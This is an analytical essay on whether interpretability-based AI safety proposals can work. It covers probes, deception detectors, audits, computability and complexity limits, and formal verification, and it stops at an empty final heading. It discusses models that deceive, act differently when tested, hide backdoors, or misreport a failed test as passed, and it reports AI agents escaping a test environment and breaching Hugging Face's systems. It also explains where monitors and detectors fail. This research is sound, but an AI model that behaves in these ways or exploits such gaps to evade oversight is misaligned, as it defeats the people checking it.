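# Judging AI safety proposals that depend on reading a system's internal states

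## What the proposals assume about internal states

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Several proposals for making AI safe depend on it. They assume that an overseer (the developer, a regulator or an outside auditor) can learn from those numbers what a system believes, intends or knows, including things it leaves out of its answers. Anyone with a copy of the network can read the numbers, but these proposals are hard to judge mainly because it is unclear whether anyone can interpret the numbers correctly and completely.

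### The numbers and how people read them

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the user types. The numbers the network computes on the way from an input to an output are called activations, and these change with every input. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new list of activations for each token at each layer.

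A model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer, and its activations have no labels, so both have to be interpreted. A readout method is any technique that turns weights or activations into a statement about the system, such as "the model takes this sentence to be false". That statement is called a readout.

The simplest useful case is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a tool for studying what the individual layers of a network contribute. A probe in general is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to predict a property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the linear version as a short formula. Choose one layer, and give each of its d activations x a coefficient w. For every token, compute

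score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

then average the scores over all the tokens and compare the average with a threshold. If a toy layer has three activations, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the coefficients are 2, −1 and 0.5, the score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the probe flags the input.

The coefficients come from examples that people have sorted into two groups. A program runs the network on all of them, records the activations, and searches for coefficients that give one group high scores and the other low ones. So the probe picks up whatever separates the groups. If the lies in the training set happen to be longer than the honest answers, it may measure length.

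Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and their results informed the probes that Google now runs in its Gemini models. The labels in that work are about as reliable as labels get, because a person can read a request and judge whether the user is asking for such help. Even with these labels, probes trained only on short inputs did badly on long ones. Labels for whether a model intends to deceive would be less reliable, because nobody can determine a model's intent by reading a request.

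### Four kinds of proposal

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines a deception detector as a method that predicts when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily needing evidence from its behaviour. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, so honest mistakes do not count. The detector would score each task as it runs, and an alarm could stop the task or call in a person. This approach rests on the hope, described in the survey *AI Deception* (2025), that a model's internal states keep traces of its true intent even if it manipulates its outputs.

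Another proposal is to train a component to report what the system knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. One network predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks good. Because the network predicted that video correctly, its calculation must account for the tampering somewhere. The paper proposes attaching the component, called the reporter, to that calculation and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

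Other proposals put the inspection before release. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require evidence that developers understand how their systems operate, for instance by having them evaluate whether their tools reliably tell deceptive models from non-deceptive ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, hopes that looking inside a model might also let developers block every jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) and establish what dangerous knowledge the model holds. In the most thorough version, which *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* describes and questions, inspectors would list every feature in the network (every internal pattern that stands for a concept) and check each one for safety.

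The last type of proposal is a formal certificate, a mathematical proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. The proof need not mention beliefs. It depends on internal states only if the specification does, which could happen if the specification requires the system to be "truthful", a requirement the paper considers.

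### Access, interpretation and certification

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a notation that helps separate the assumptions these proposals make. Let ψ be the fact that an auditor wants to establish, S the information that the auditor can obtain from the model, and h the method that turns S into an estimate, h(S). Access concerns whether S contains the right numbers, while interpretation concerns h and whether we know what those numbers mean. Certification means showing that h(S) agrees with ψ and that S and h together leave out nothing relevant.

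| Proposal | Access | Interpretation | Certification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception detector | Activations during every task | Reading a high score as an attempt to deceive | Known cases of deception and honesty to compare with the alarms |
| Reporter | The predicting network's internal calculation | Translating that calculation into human terms | Evidence about answers that its trainers cannot check |
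| Inspection before release | All the weights, and activations on well-chosen inputs | Saying what each relevant part does | Grounds for believing that the search skipped nothing |
| Formal certificate | An exact description of the system | Turning words like "harm" into mathematics | A checked proof, plus evidence that the world model is accurate |

A developer that trains a network also stores its weights and can record any of its activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this white-box access, and its definition also includes the freedom to train the model further. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access covers the range in between.

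White-box access lets a developer read a system's internal numbers without knowing what they mean, because training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs and leaves no record of what any number stands for. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that nobody can inspect an AI system's goals directly. It makes a more qualified claim about honesty, which is that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true but in other cases lack insight into what, "if anything", it does. The word "dishonest" has no working definition in those other cases.

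Certification also requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the method under test. Goyal and colleagues could score their simulated audits because they had it. For each of two audit tasks, they trained more than a thousand small classifiers and knew the right answer for every one. For the third, they used a collection of model replies that came labeled as lies or honest answers. A developer who wants to know whether its newest model intends to deceive has no independently known answer to check against.

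According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access to the leading systems, at the developer's discretion, and access to model internals is "currently highly limited". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports, but that word is open to wide interpretation. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their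 report.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders examine the internal states with the same access as the developer and the same trouble interpreting them. If the weights are not published, an outsider who is told that "the internal inspection was clean" has to trust the developer about what the measurements were, what they mean, and what evidence supports that meaning.

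### Limits in principle and shortfalls in practice

A proposal can fail at interpretation or certification because of a limit in principle, which no method of a stated kind can overcome under stated assumptions. It can also fail because of a shortfall in practice, which means that current methods are inadequate but no known theorem rules out better ones.

The reporter is a small example of a limit in principle. Its trainers can only use questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that such training might produce. The "direct translator" converts the network's own picture of events into human terms, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two agree on every question that people answer correctly, so they earn the same training score. They give different answers when the camera shows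 a fake diamond that no person could tell from a real one.

A method that picks a reporter purely by its score on those questions therefore cannot tell the two apart, however much data of that sort it gets. If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. The argument does not cover methods that use richer training questions or favour the direct translator on some other ground. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines both approaches and gives counterexamples to the versions it tries, but still sees little reason to believe that the problem as a whole is insurmountable.

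*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* predicts that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will give highly reliable protection against systems far more capable than people. Its author once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The essay bases its prediction on the errors of current tools and on a general doubt that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system. It does not claim to prove the prediction, and it calls forecasting research progress "a highly questionable endeavour". Even if its pessimism is fully justified, it describes a shortfall in practice. So does the *Singapore Consensus*, which judges that current formal methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave but adds that further work may change this.

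If a proposal runs into a limit in principle, better engineering will not help, so its proponent has to drop an assumption or change the kind of method. If the method falls short in practice, the right request is for evidence that it already works on a system like the one in question.

### Rewriting a proposal as a testable claim

A proposal can't be judged until it is specific enough to be wrong. The rule "release the model only if no intent to deceive is found" is too vague, because a model would pass even if the inspector found nothing only because the tool was broken.

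Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studies probes that serve as alarms on AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. He lists eight things that a claim about such an alarm has to fix:

- the property it predicts
- what an observer without the activations could see at the same moment
- which cases count as separate
- when the reading takes place
- what a single alarm covers
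- which simpler method it has to beat
- how its operators set the threshold
- what it costs to run and to act on

The release rule most needs a clearer definition of the property it depends on, intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe. They also describe a language model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It misleads Alice, but it is probably carrying out a conditioned response and not trying to make her believe anything in particular. The rule has to specify whether such a model counts as intending to deceive. If it doesn't count, evaluators need a way to distinguish it from a model that does, for example by changing what the listener seems to believe and checking whether the model's behaviour changes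 too.

The claim must specify a set of situations that can be sampled. A developer can sample from the coding tasks it plans to give the model, but not from everything the model might ever do. The developer can also make sure the sample includes tasks where the model would gain from a false report. The claim must also state whether its false alarm rate is per reading or per task. If a probe takes ten readings during a task and the readings are independent, a 5% false alarm rate per reading becomes about 40% per harmless task, by Gao's arithmetic.

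With those choices made, the rule rests on a claim like this one:

> On coding tasks of the kind we will give this model, the detector misses at most 1 in 100 of the tasks where the model tries to make its overseers believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. It wrongly flags at most 1 in 20 of the other tasks. We set the threshold in advance, using a separate set of tasks.

The figures are placeholders. The 1 in 100 is a miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the method fails to flag, and the 1 in 20 is a false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. A claim needs both, because a detector can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. A probe's good overall score does not determine either rate. In one of Gao's tests, of agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker, a probe that ranked cases well caught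 none of the 38 harmful ones at the threshold he had fixed beforehand, though he considers that sample too small.

The rewritten claim can be tested by running the detector on tasks with known answers and counting how often it is right. However, Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They describe such claims as difficult to establish at best, and "possibly underdetermined", for current language models. Rewriting the claim therefore doesn't make the proposal sound, but it does show that the missing evidence is a set of reliably labeled examples.

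The claim that the reporter answers honestly also needs to be made precise, as a claim about its error rate on a stated set of questions that its trainers could not answer but someone else can. A formal certificate is already precise, but the world model it relies on has to be tested.

### Finding a flaw and showing its absence

Another problem with the release rule is that it relies on finding nothing. Suppose instead that the detector goes off, and people check the logs and find that the model reported a failed test as passed to get its work accepted. That one case refutes the claim that the model does not deceive. This holds however much of the network is still not understood and however poorly the detector does on other tasks, because the proof is in the logs and the detector was only used to decide where to look.

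The example is weaker if the readout is the only evidence. A commenter who agreed with most of the essay about interpretability and deceptive AI doubted that anyone could convince other people they had caught a deceptive AI without evidence from its behaviour. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, describes one way to get such evidence. Inspectors look for an internal variable that represents the model's "belief about whether it is safe to misbehave" and turn it up. If the model then behaves badly, its earlier good behaviour was probably an act. If it still behaves well, there may have been no act, or the inspectors may have turned up the wrong variable, and they cannot tell which from this test.

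To show that a flaw is absent, inspectors need to cover everything relevant, starting with the inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The evaluators may have done their work well, but users tried inputs that the evaluators had not.

Coverage of the internals is harder to measure. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in fairly small language models, and the best reached over 90% accuracy. They then looked for other directions (sets of coefficients) that carry the same signal, and found about 20 in one model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Some of these may only be correlates of one underlying process, but an inspector who sees no activity along one direction still hasn't checked the rest.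 *Safety Cases* makes the general point that interpretability methods may work at too coarse a resolution and miss unintended reasoning, and that this is hard to rule out.

In the discussion of the same essay, one commenter proposed that anyone who understands 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understand, which would avoid the question of how much of a network people have to understand. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model that it addressed. If this informal estimate is roughly right, the first commenter's proposal is not feasible yet.

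A developer can hope to show that deception is absent only within stated bounds. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5%. The same arithmetic applies to misses. If a detector catches 59 out of 59 independent cases of real deception, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of cases drawn in the same way. The claim does not cover cases drawn differently. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about a system that picks up on features unique to the test environment and behaves differently there. Against such a system, another thousand test cases drawn in the same way would not help.

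## Checking the proposal against limits on what can be computed or observed

Once a proposal is specific enough to test, the next step is to check whether a theorem already rules it out, since testing can't help if one does. Theorems about computation can show that, although an answer exists, no procedure finds it in every case, or none finds it in a reasonable time. Theorems about observation can show that two systems may differ in the way that matters and still produce identical evidence.

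### Rice's theorem

The broadest computational result is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns behavioural properties of programs. These depend only on the output a program gives for each input, so "never prints the administrator's password" is one, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, builds a much larger argument on the theorem, which it states roughly as follows. Each possible program has a number x, and φₓ is the function that program x computes, which is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. If a set P contains some of these functions but not all of them, no algorithm can take an arbitrary x and always decide correctly whether φₓ is in P.

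The proof starts from the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when it runs on w. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction.

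A checker that always decides correctly whether a program ever prints the password could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program M and input w, we can write a program N that ignores its own input, runs M on w without showing the output, and prints the password if that run finishes. N prints the password exactly when M stops on w, so checking N would settle whether M stops. The same construction works for every other property the theorem covers. A program that never returns anything either has the property or lacks it, and once M stops, N can imitate a program of the opposite kind.

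This is a limit in principle on a single procedure that has to be right about all programs. It may still be possible to judge a particular program. For example, the one-line program `print("hello")` clearly never prints the password. A checker can also avoid the limit by sometimes answering "can't tell", though a developer who releases only the programs it approves will reject some safe ones.

Rice's theorem also doesn't cover what readout methods measure, because it applies only to behavioural properties. Two networks can give the same output for every input and have different weights, so "layer 20 represents this sentence as false" is not a behavioural property. Gumbau Mezquita treats safety as behavioural, arguing that what matters is what the system does. That is fair for safety itself, but a readout is evidence about safety, and the theorem doesn't rule out such evidence.

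### A fixed network with a limited input

A language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, and the calculation for each one finishes. (If the model picks its words partly at random, the random numbers count as part of the input.) In principle, a developer could run every input and look at every output. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed, finite system has a given property.

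Checking every input would take too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs of just ten tokens. A machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe, and each further token multiplies the time by 50,000. Chess, which the preprint uses as its illustration, is similar. Perfect play is computable in principle, but the game has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to carry out the computation.

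For a fixed network, the obstacle is the size of the search. A better method than enumeration might reduce it, for instance by proving something about a whole range of inputs at once. Even a complete enumeration would only show which output the network produces for each input. It would not show what the network represented internally while producing those outputs, and somebody would still have to judge which of them were lies.

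### Memory and tools

Developers increasingly deploy a model with files it can write to, programs it can run and websites it can consult. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), an unreviewed preprint on the limits of AI evaluation, points out that the system can be defined as either the bare model, for which a tool's result is just another input, or the deployed system, which includes the tools and the prompt template. Under the second definition, changing any tool or the prompt template produces a different system that may behave differently.

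The finite table of inputs and outputs describes only the model alone. An agent that stores notes and reads them back can respond differently to the same message on different days. If its storage could grow without limit and the model followed simple rules reliably, the combination could carry out any computation. Rice's theorem would then apply to any procedure meant to decide whether each such agent will ever send the password. Real storage is finite, so enumeration is still possible in principle, but one gigabyte has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible contents.

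A proposal can avoid much of this difficulty by making a weaker claim. A deception detector that scores each step as the agent takes it evaluates one finite calculation at a time, so nobody has to predict everything the agent will ever do. A developer can also cap the agent's steps and memory. A pre-release inspection of the model alone avoids less of the difficulty, because its result doesn't automatically apply to the model with tools attached.

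### The claim that alignment is unverifiable in general

Gumbau Mezquita makes a much stronger claim, that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI system. He answers the point about finite systems with Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. So no algorithm can certify a system across every possible finite hardware configuration. The mathematics is standard, but a developer normally needs a result only for the hardware it uses.

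His main new argument is about systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ and on the safety property P, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. This is Rice's theorem applied to a different property. He then concludes that even when a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will still be safe after its next modification.

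The last step of the preprint's argument doesn't follow. The theorem covers all programs, not just safe ones, and its proof relies on a program that is unsafe to begin with. The conclusion fails in the preprint's own example, where the property is "gives an answer for every input" and the rule turns each program into one that answers at most one input. Every program that has the property loses it at the next step, so an algorithm that always predicts "lost" is right about all of them. The conclusion does hold for some other rules, so the argument needs a stronger assumption about the rule than the preprint makes.

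Even a repaired version would depend on three assumptions: the system can carry out any computation, it can rewrite itself in any computable way, and one verifier has to handle every case. A developer who trains a successor model can store it and inspect it as a fixed system before running it. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a series of certificates issued one at a time never guarantees that the system will stay safe. He is right, and this would matter a lot for a system that kept rewriting itself while in use, but it matters much less if every new version has to pass inspection before anyone runs it.

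### How hard it is to find a circuit

A computable answer can still take too long to compute. Many inspections look for a circuit, meaning the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, analyses how hard many versions of this search are. It covers multi-layer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of neurons (units that each compute one activation). Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results also bear on searches for individual neurons in those parts of a transformer.

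In the basic version, the searcher gets a network M, an input x and a number u. The task is to find a set C of at most u neurons that gives the same output on its own, so that C(x) = M(x), or to report that there isn't one. Adolfi and colleagues call C a sufficient circuit. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, sets of neurons. That is too many to try, so the search is practical only if some method can avoid checking them all.

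Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

| What the inspector asks for | Difficulty |
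| --- | --- |
| A sufficient circuit of at most u neurons, for one input | NP-complete |
| The same, but the circuit must match the network on every input | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| At most u neurons that produce the output for input y when they get their activations from y and the rest of the network runs on other given inputs | NP-complete |
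| A small set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete (as hard as NP-complete problems), but feasible if the set is small |
| Neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on every counterexample | Polynomial time |
| A sufficient circuit for one input, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time |

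The query about concept neurons is easy because a program can test each neuron separately. According to Adolfi and colleagues, it stays easy if the neurons must also affect the output. Searching for a small sufficient circuit is still hard when the network is shallow. The search is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every input, because checking just one candidate then requires comparing the two across all inputs.

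Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation for finding the smallest circuit. One allows the circuit to exceed the smallest by a fixed number of neurons, another gets as close to the smallest as the user likes in exchange for more computing time, and three allow an algorithm to occasionally fail or run slowly. None of the five works for the hard searches for sufficient circuits, for neurons to remove or for activations to swap. The paper leaves open another kind, in which the circuit only has to approximate the network's output.

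A proposal can also relax the demand for a small circuit. For one input, a researcher can start with the whole network, delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The resulting circuit reproduces the output, and the restored neuron is known to be essential to it. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. However, other neurons in the circuit may be useless, and the circuit may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method that also removes one component at a time. In their view, the method is good at finding such circuits, but people expect more from the circuits than the search can provide.

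#### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks. The proofs translate other hard problems into questions about networks, but training might never produce networks like the ones in those questions. The satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet programs often solve large practical instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues prove that several of the single-input searches can be translated into satisfiability problems, so inspectors could use those programs for these searches.

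They accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they judge that the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the full network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly reports that the circuits one method finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method could also give unstable results if several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well. We don't yet know whether the hard cases are common among trained networks, so for now the poor results show only that current methods fall short in practice.

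*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argued that researchers can fully reverse-engineer neural networks, with about as much effort as it takes to interpret biological ones. Its main reason was that researchers can see every number in an artificial network exactly and run any experiment they like on it. The complexity results don't contradict any of this, but seeing every number doesn't shorten a search through 10³⁰¹ sets of neurons.

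It matters a lot whether a proposal depends on finding a circuit or on showing that none exists. If a developer presents a circuit that they say reproduces the output on a certain input, anyone with the weights can check this by running it, however hard the circuit was to find. Settling a claim that no circuit of at most u neurons does something is as hard as the search itself, and a failed search is weak evidence for the claim if the method often misses circuits.

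### What behaviour alone can establish

Unlimited computing power would remove the difficulties of searching for circuits, but it would not help an overseer whose evidence is the same whether or not the system is safe. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, makes this argument about behavioural tests. A finite test verifies how a model behaves in every situation only if no model with different behaviour would give the same probabilities for the test's results. Suppose one model always follows its developer's rules, while another follows them only when something in the input suggests a test. If the test always contains such a signal, both models produce the same results.

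The conclusion follows almost directly from three assumptions: models of the second kind are possible, they can detect some sign of being tested, and the overseer sees only behaviour. A finite test can fail to distinguish two models even without such a sign, because models that differ only on inputs outside the test get the same score. The usual remedy is to sample test cases at random from real use, but this fails if a model can detect that it is being tested, which is the worry Dalrymple and colleagues raised.

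Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit, but behaved differently when the context only implied it. This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. His argument still allows behavioural tests to find failures and to support conclusions about the conditions they cover.

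Mahran reaches a related conclusion without assuming that the model notices tests. If a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, then there is a way for it to respond exactly as the weaker model would, and no behavioural test would reveal the difference. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. The proof establishes only that such a way of responding exists, not that a real model could work it out or would want to.

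Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, another unreviewed preprint, argue that a supervisor who reads only a model's text can't reliably tell an answer based on knowledge from a plausible fabrication. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, the model should answer with probability at least 1 − ε, and if it doesn't, the model should decline with probability at least 1 − ε. A model with no information beyond the question must have the same probabilities of answering and declining in both cases. If ε is below 0.5, the two required probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such model can meet both requirements.

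That proof is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer internal access. If the question is the only information the model has, its activations are also the same whether or not the study exists, so reading them wouldn't help.

Their second proof is more relevant. It lets the model consult documents and assumes that checking some answers takes more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor then has to reward such an answer equally whether it is true or made up, so training on those rewards cannot teach the model the difference. An additional signal could help here, and Mason and Anand propose the entropy of each token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, entropy scored 0.757 at separating sound answers from fabrications, while no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The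 text therefore carried some information in practice, although it carries none in the case the theorem describes. For made-up citations, the relationship between entropy and fabrication was reversed.

### What internal access adds, and what a probe throws away

Unlike the tester in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, an overseer with the weights has the information needed to distinguish any two bare models that behave differently. The weights, together with the rules for running the network, determine its output for every input, so two such models must differ in their weights or in those rules. The theorem therefore does not apply to this overseer, who must still extract the relevant information using readout methods that discard most of it.

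Mahran states this formally. Let φ(s) be the network's internal representation of an input s, and let p be a probe that reads it. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, the representations must differ, so the network distinguishes the inputs in some way. If the readings are equal, the network may or may not distinguish them.

The toy probe from the previous section shows how this happens. It computed 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and the activations 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 gave a score of 1.2. The activations 0.5, 0 and 0.4 also give 1.2. If the network produces one set when it answers honestly and the other when it answers deceptively, the probe's score can't distinguish the two answers. A linear probe on a real model reduces thousands of activations to a single number, so there are far more ways for different activations to get the same score.

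Failing to find a feature shows that it is absent only if the method preserves all the information in the representation it reads. A complete recording of the activations does this, but only because nobody has interpreted it yet. A difference between two readings proves only that the network draws some distinction, which may be one of length rather than honesty.

This is a limit in principle on any readout that merges representations. It follows almost directly from the definitions, so the preprint's lack of review is not a serious worry here. Some of Mahran's other results need stronger assumptions. He treats two inputs as either fully distinguishable to a system or not at all, and he excludes systems that carry stored information from one test to the next. He leaves open whether the theory extends to distinctions that a network makes only weakly or unreliably.

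Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest builder can give some kinds of model hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection detects, even with all the weights and training data. In the unreviewed preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko argues that this protection from detection disappears if the hidden behaviour enters only through the training labels and the inspector has enough labelled examples of what triggers it.

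### Telling whether a cited theorem applies

Most of these theorems have the form "for every method of a certain kind, there is a case in which it fails". To find out whether one applies to a proposal, compare the theorem's assumptions with what the proposal needs:

- Does the method have to work for every possible system, or for one that the developer has already built? Rice's theorem only affects the first.
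- May the method make mistakes at a stated rate, or decline to answer? A proof that no method is always right doesn't exclude one that is right 99% of the time on a stated set of tasks.
- What does the overseer get to see? A theorem about text doesn't cover someone who has the activations, unless the activations would be the same in both cases too.
- Does the proposal need the smallest explanation, or will any explanation that passes its checks do?
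- Does it conclude something from having found nothing?
- Is the builder trustworthy?

If the theorem comes from an unreviewed preprint, it is also worth checking whether the author proved the quoted conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is valid, but it does not establish the sentence that people are likely to quote.

The claim from the previous section is that a detector misses at most 1 in 100 deceptive coding tasks and wrongly flags at most 1 in 20 of the others. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the claim concerns one system and allows errors. The hardness of finding circuits doesn't rule it out either, because training a probe doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Santos-Grueiro's argument does apply to the evidence for the claim if the developer decides which test tasks were deceptive solely from the model's behavior.

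The developer might instead claim, "Our inspection shows that the model contains no mechanism for deception." Mahran's result applies if the inspection used probes that merge representations. If the inspectors searched for circuits, the complexity results are a reason to ask how often their search finds a circuit known to be there.

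## Asking for a mathematical proof instead of a readout

None of those theorems stops a developer from proving something about one particular network, and such a proof can cover inputs that no tester has tried. Researchers in neural network verification write programs to find such proofs.

### What a proof certifies

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem in its usual form. The user supplies a network f and two formulas, one describing a set of inputs and the other describing unsafe outputs. The verifier then looks for an input x in the set whose output f(x) is unsafe. If it proves that there isn't one, every input in the set gives a safe output.

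Suppose the network classifies traffic signs. The set might contain every picture that differs from one photo of a stop sign by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. An output is unsafe if some other sign gets a higher score than "stop". A proof that no picture in the set produces an unsafe output covers an enormous number of pictures, but they are all near-copies of one photo, so it doesn't show that the network recognises stop signs in general. The proof also holds only for the weights the verifier analysed, so anyone relying on it needs to know that those are the weights in use.

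### Bound propagation on two neurons

Verifiers usually work by bound propagation. They start from the range of the inputs and calculate a range for each activation, layer by layer. This goes wrong even in a very small network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The ReLU function leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Call the neurons' activations a and b, and let the output be y = a − b. Since a and b are always equal, y is always 0.

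The cheapest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

1. The input x lies between 0 and 1.
2. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a lies between ReLU(0) = 0 and ReLU(1) = 1.
3. By the same calculation, b lies between 0 and 1.
4. The smallest possible a − b is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The answer, −1 to 1, is correct but too wide to be useful. To reach y = 1, the network would need a = 1 and b = 0, so x would have to be 1 and 0 at the same time. Interval arithmetic includes this case because it treats a and b as independent, even though both come from the same x. If a later layer multiplies y by 10, the range grows to −10 to 10.

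One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. On the piece from 0.3 to 0.4, both activations lie between 0.3 and 0.4, so y lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Ten pieces give that bound for the whole range, and a hundred pieces give −0.01 to 0.01. This takes little computation with one input, but cutting each pixel's range into ten for a small image of 784 pixels produces 10⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

Another remedy is to track each value as a formula instead of a range. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so this gives the exact answer, y = x − x = 0. An exact answer is harder to get if x can be anything from −1 to 1, because each neuron is then off for some inputs and on for others. An exact method may have to treat those cases separately, and n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers often compromise by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least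 x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and by the same reasoning at least −½. This halves the error of interval arithmetic for little extra work, but the bounds are still loose because y is always 0.

Interval arithmetic cannot give a tighter bound on this network without splitting the range, because it discards information needed to do so. Other methods keep more of that information but take more computation. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard in the worst case, as are many of the circuit searches in the previous section.

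### Shorter proofs from better understanding

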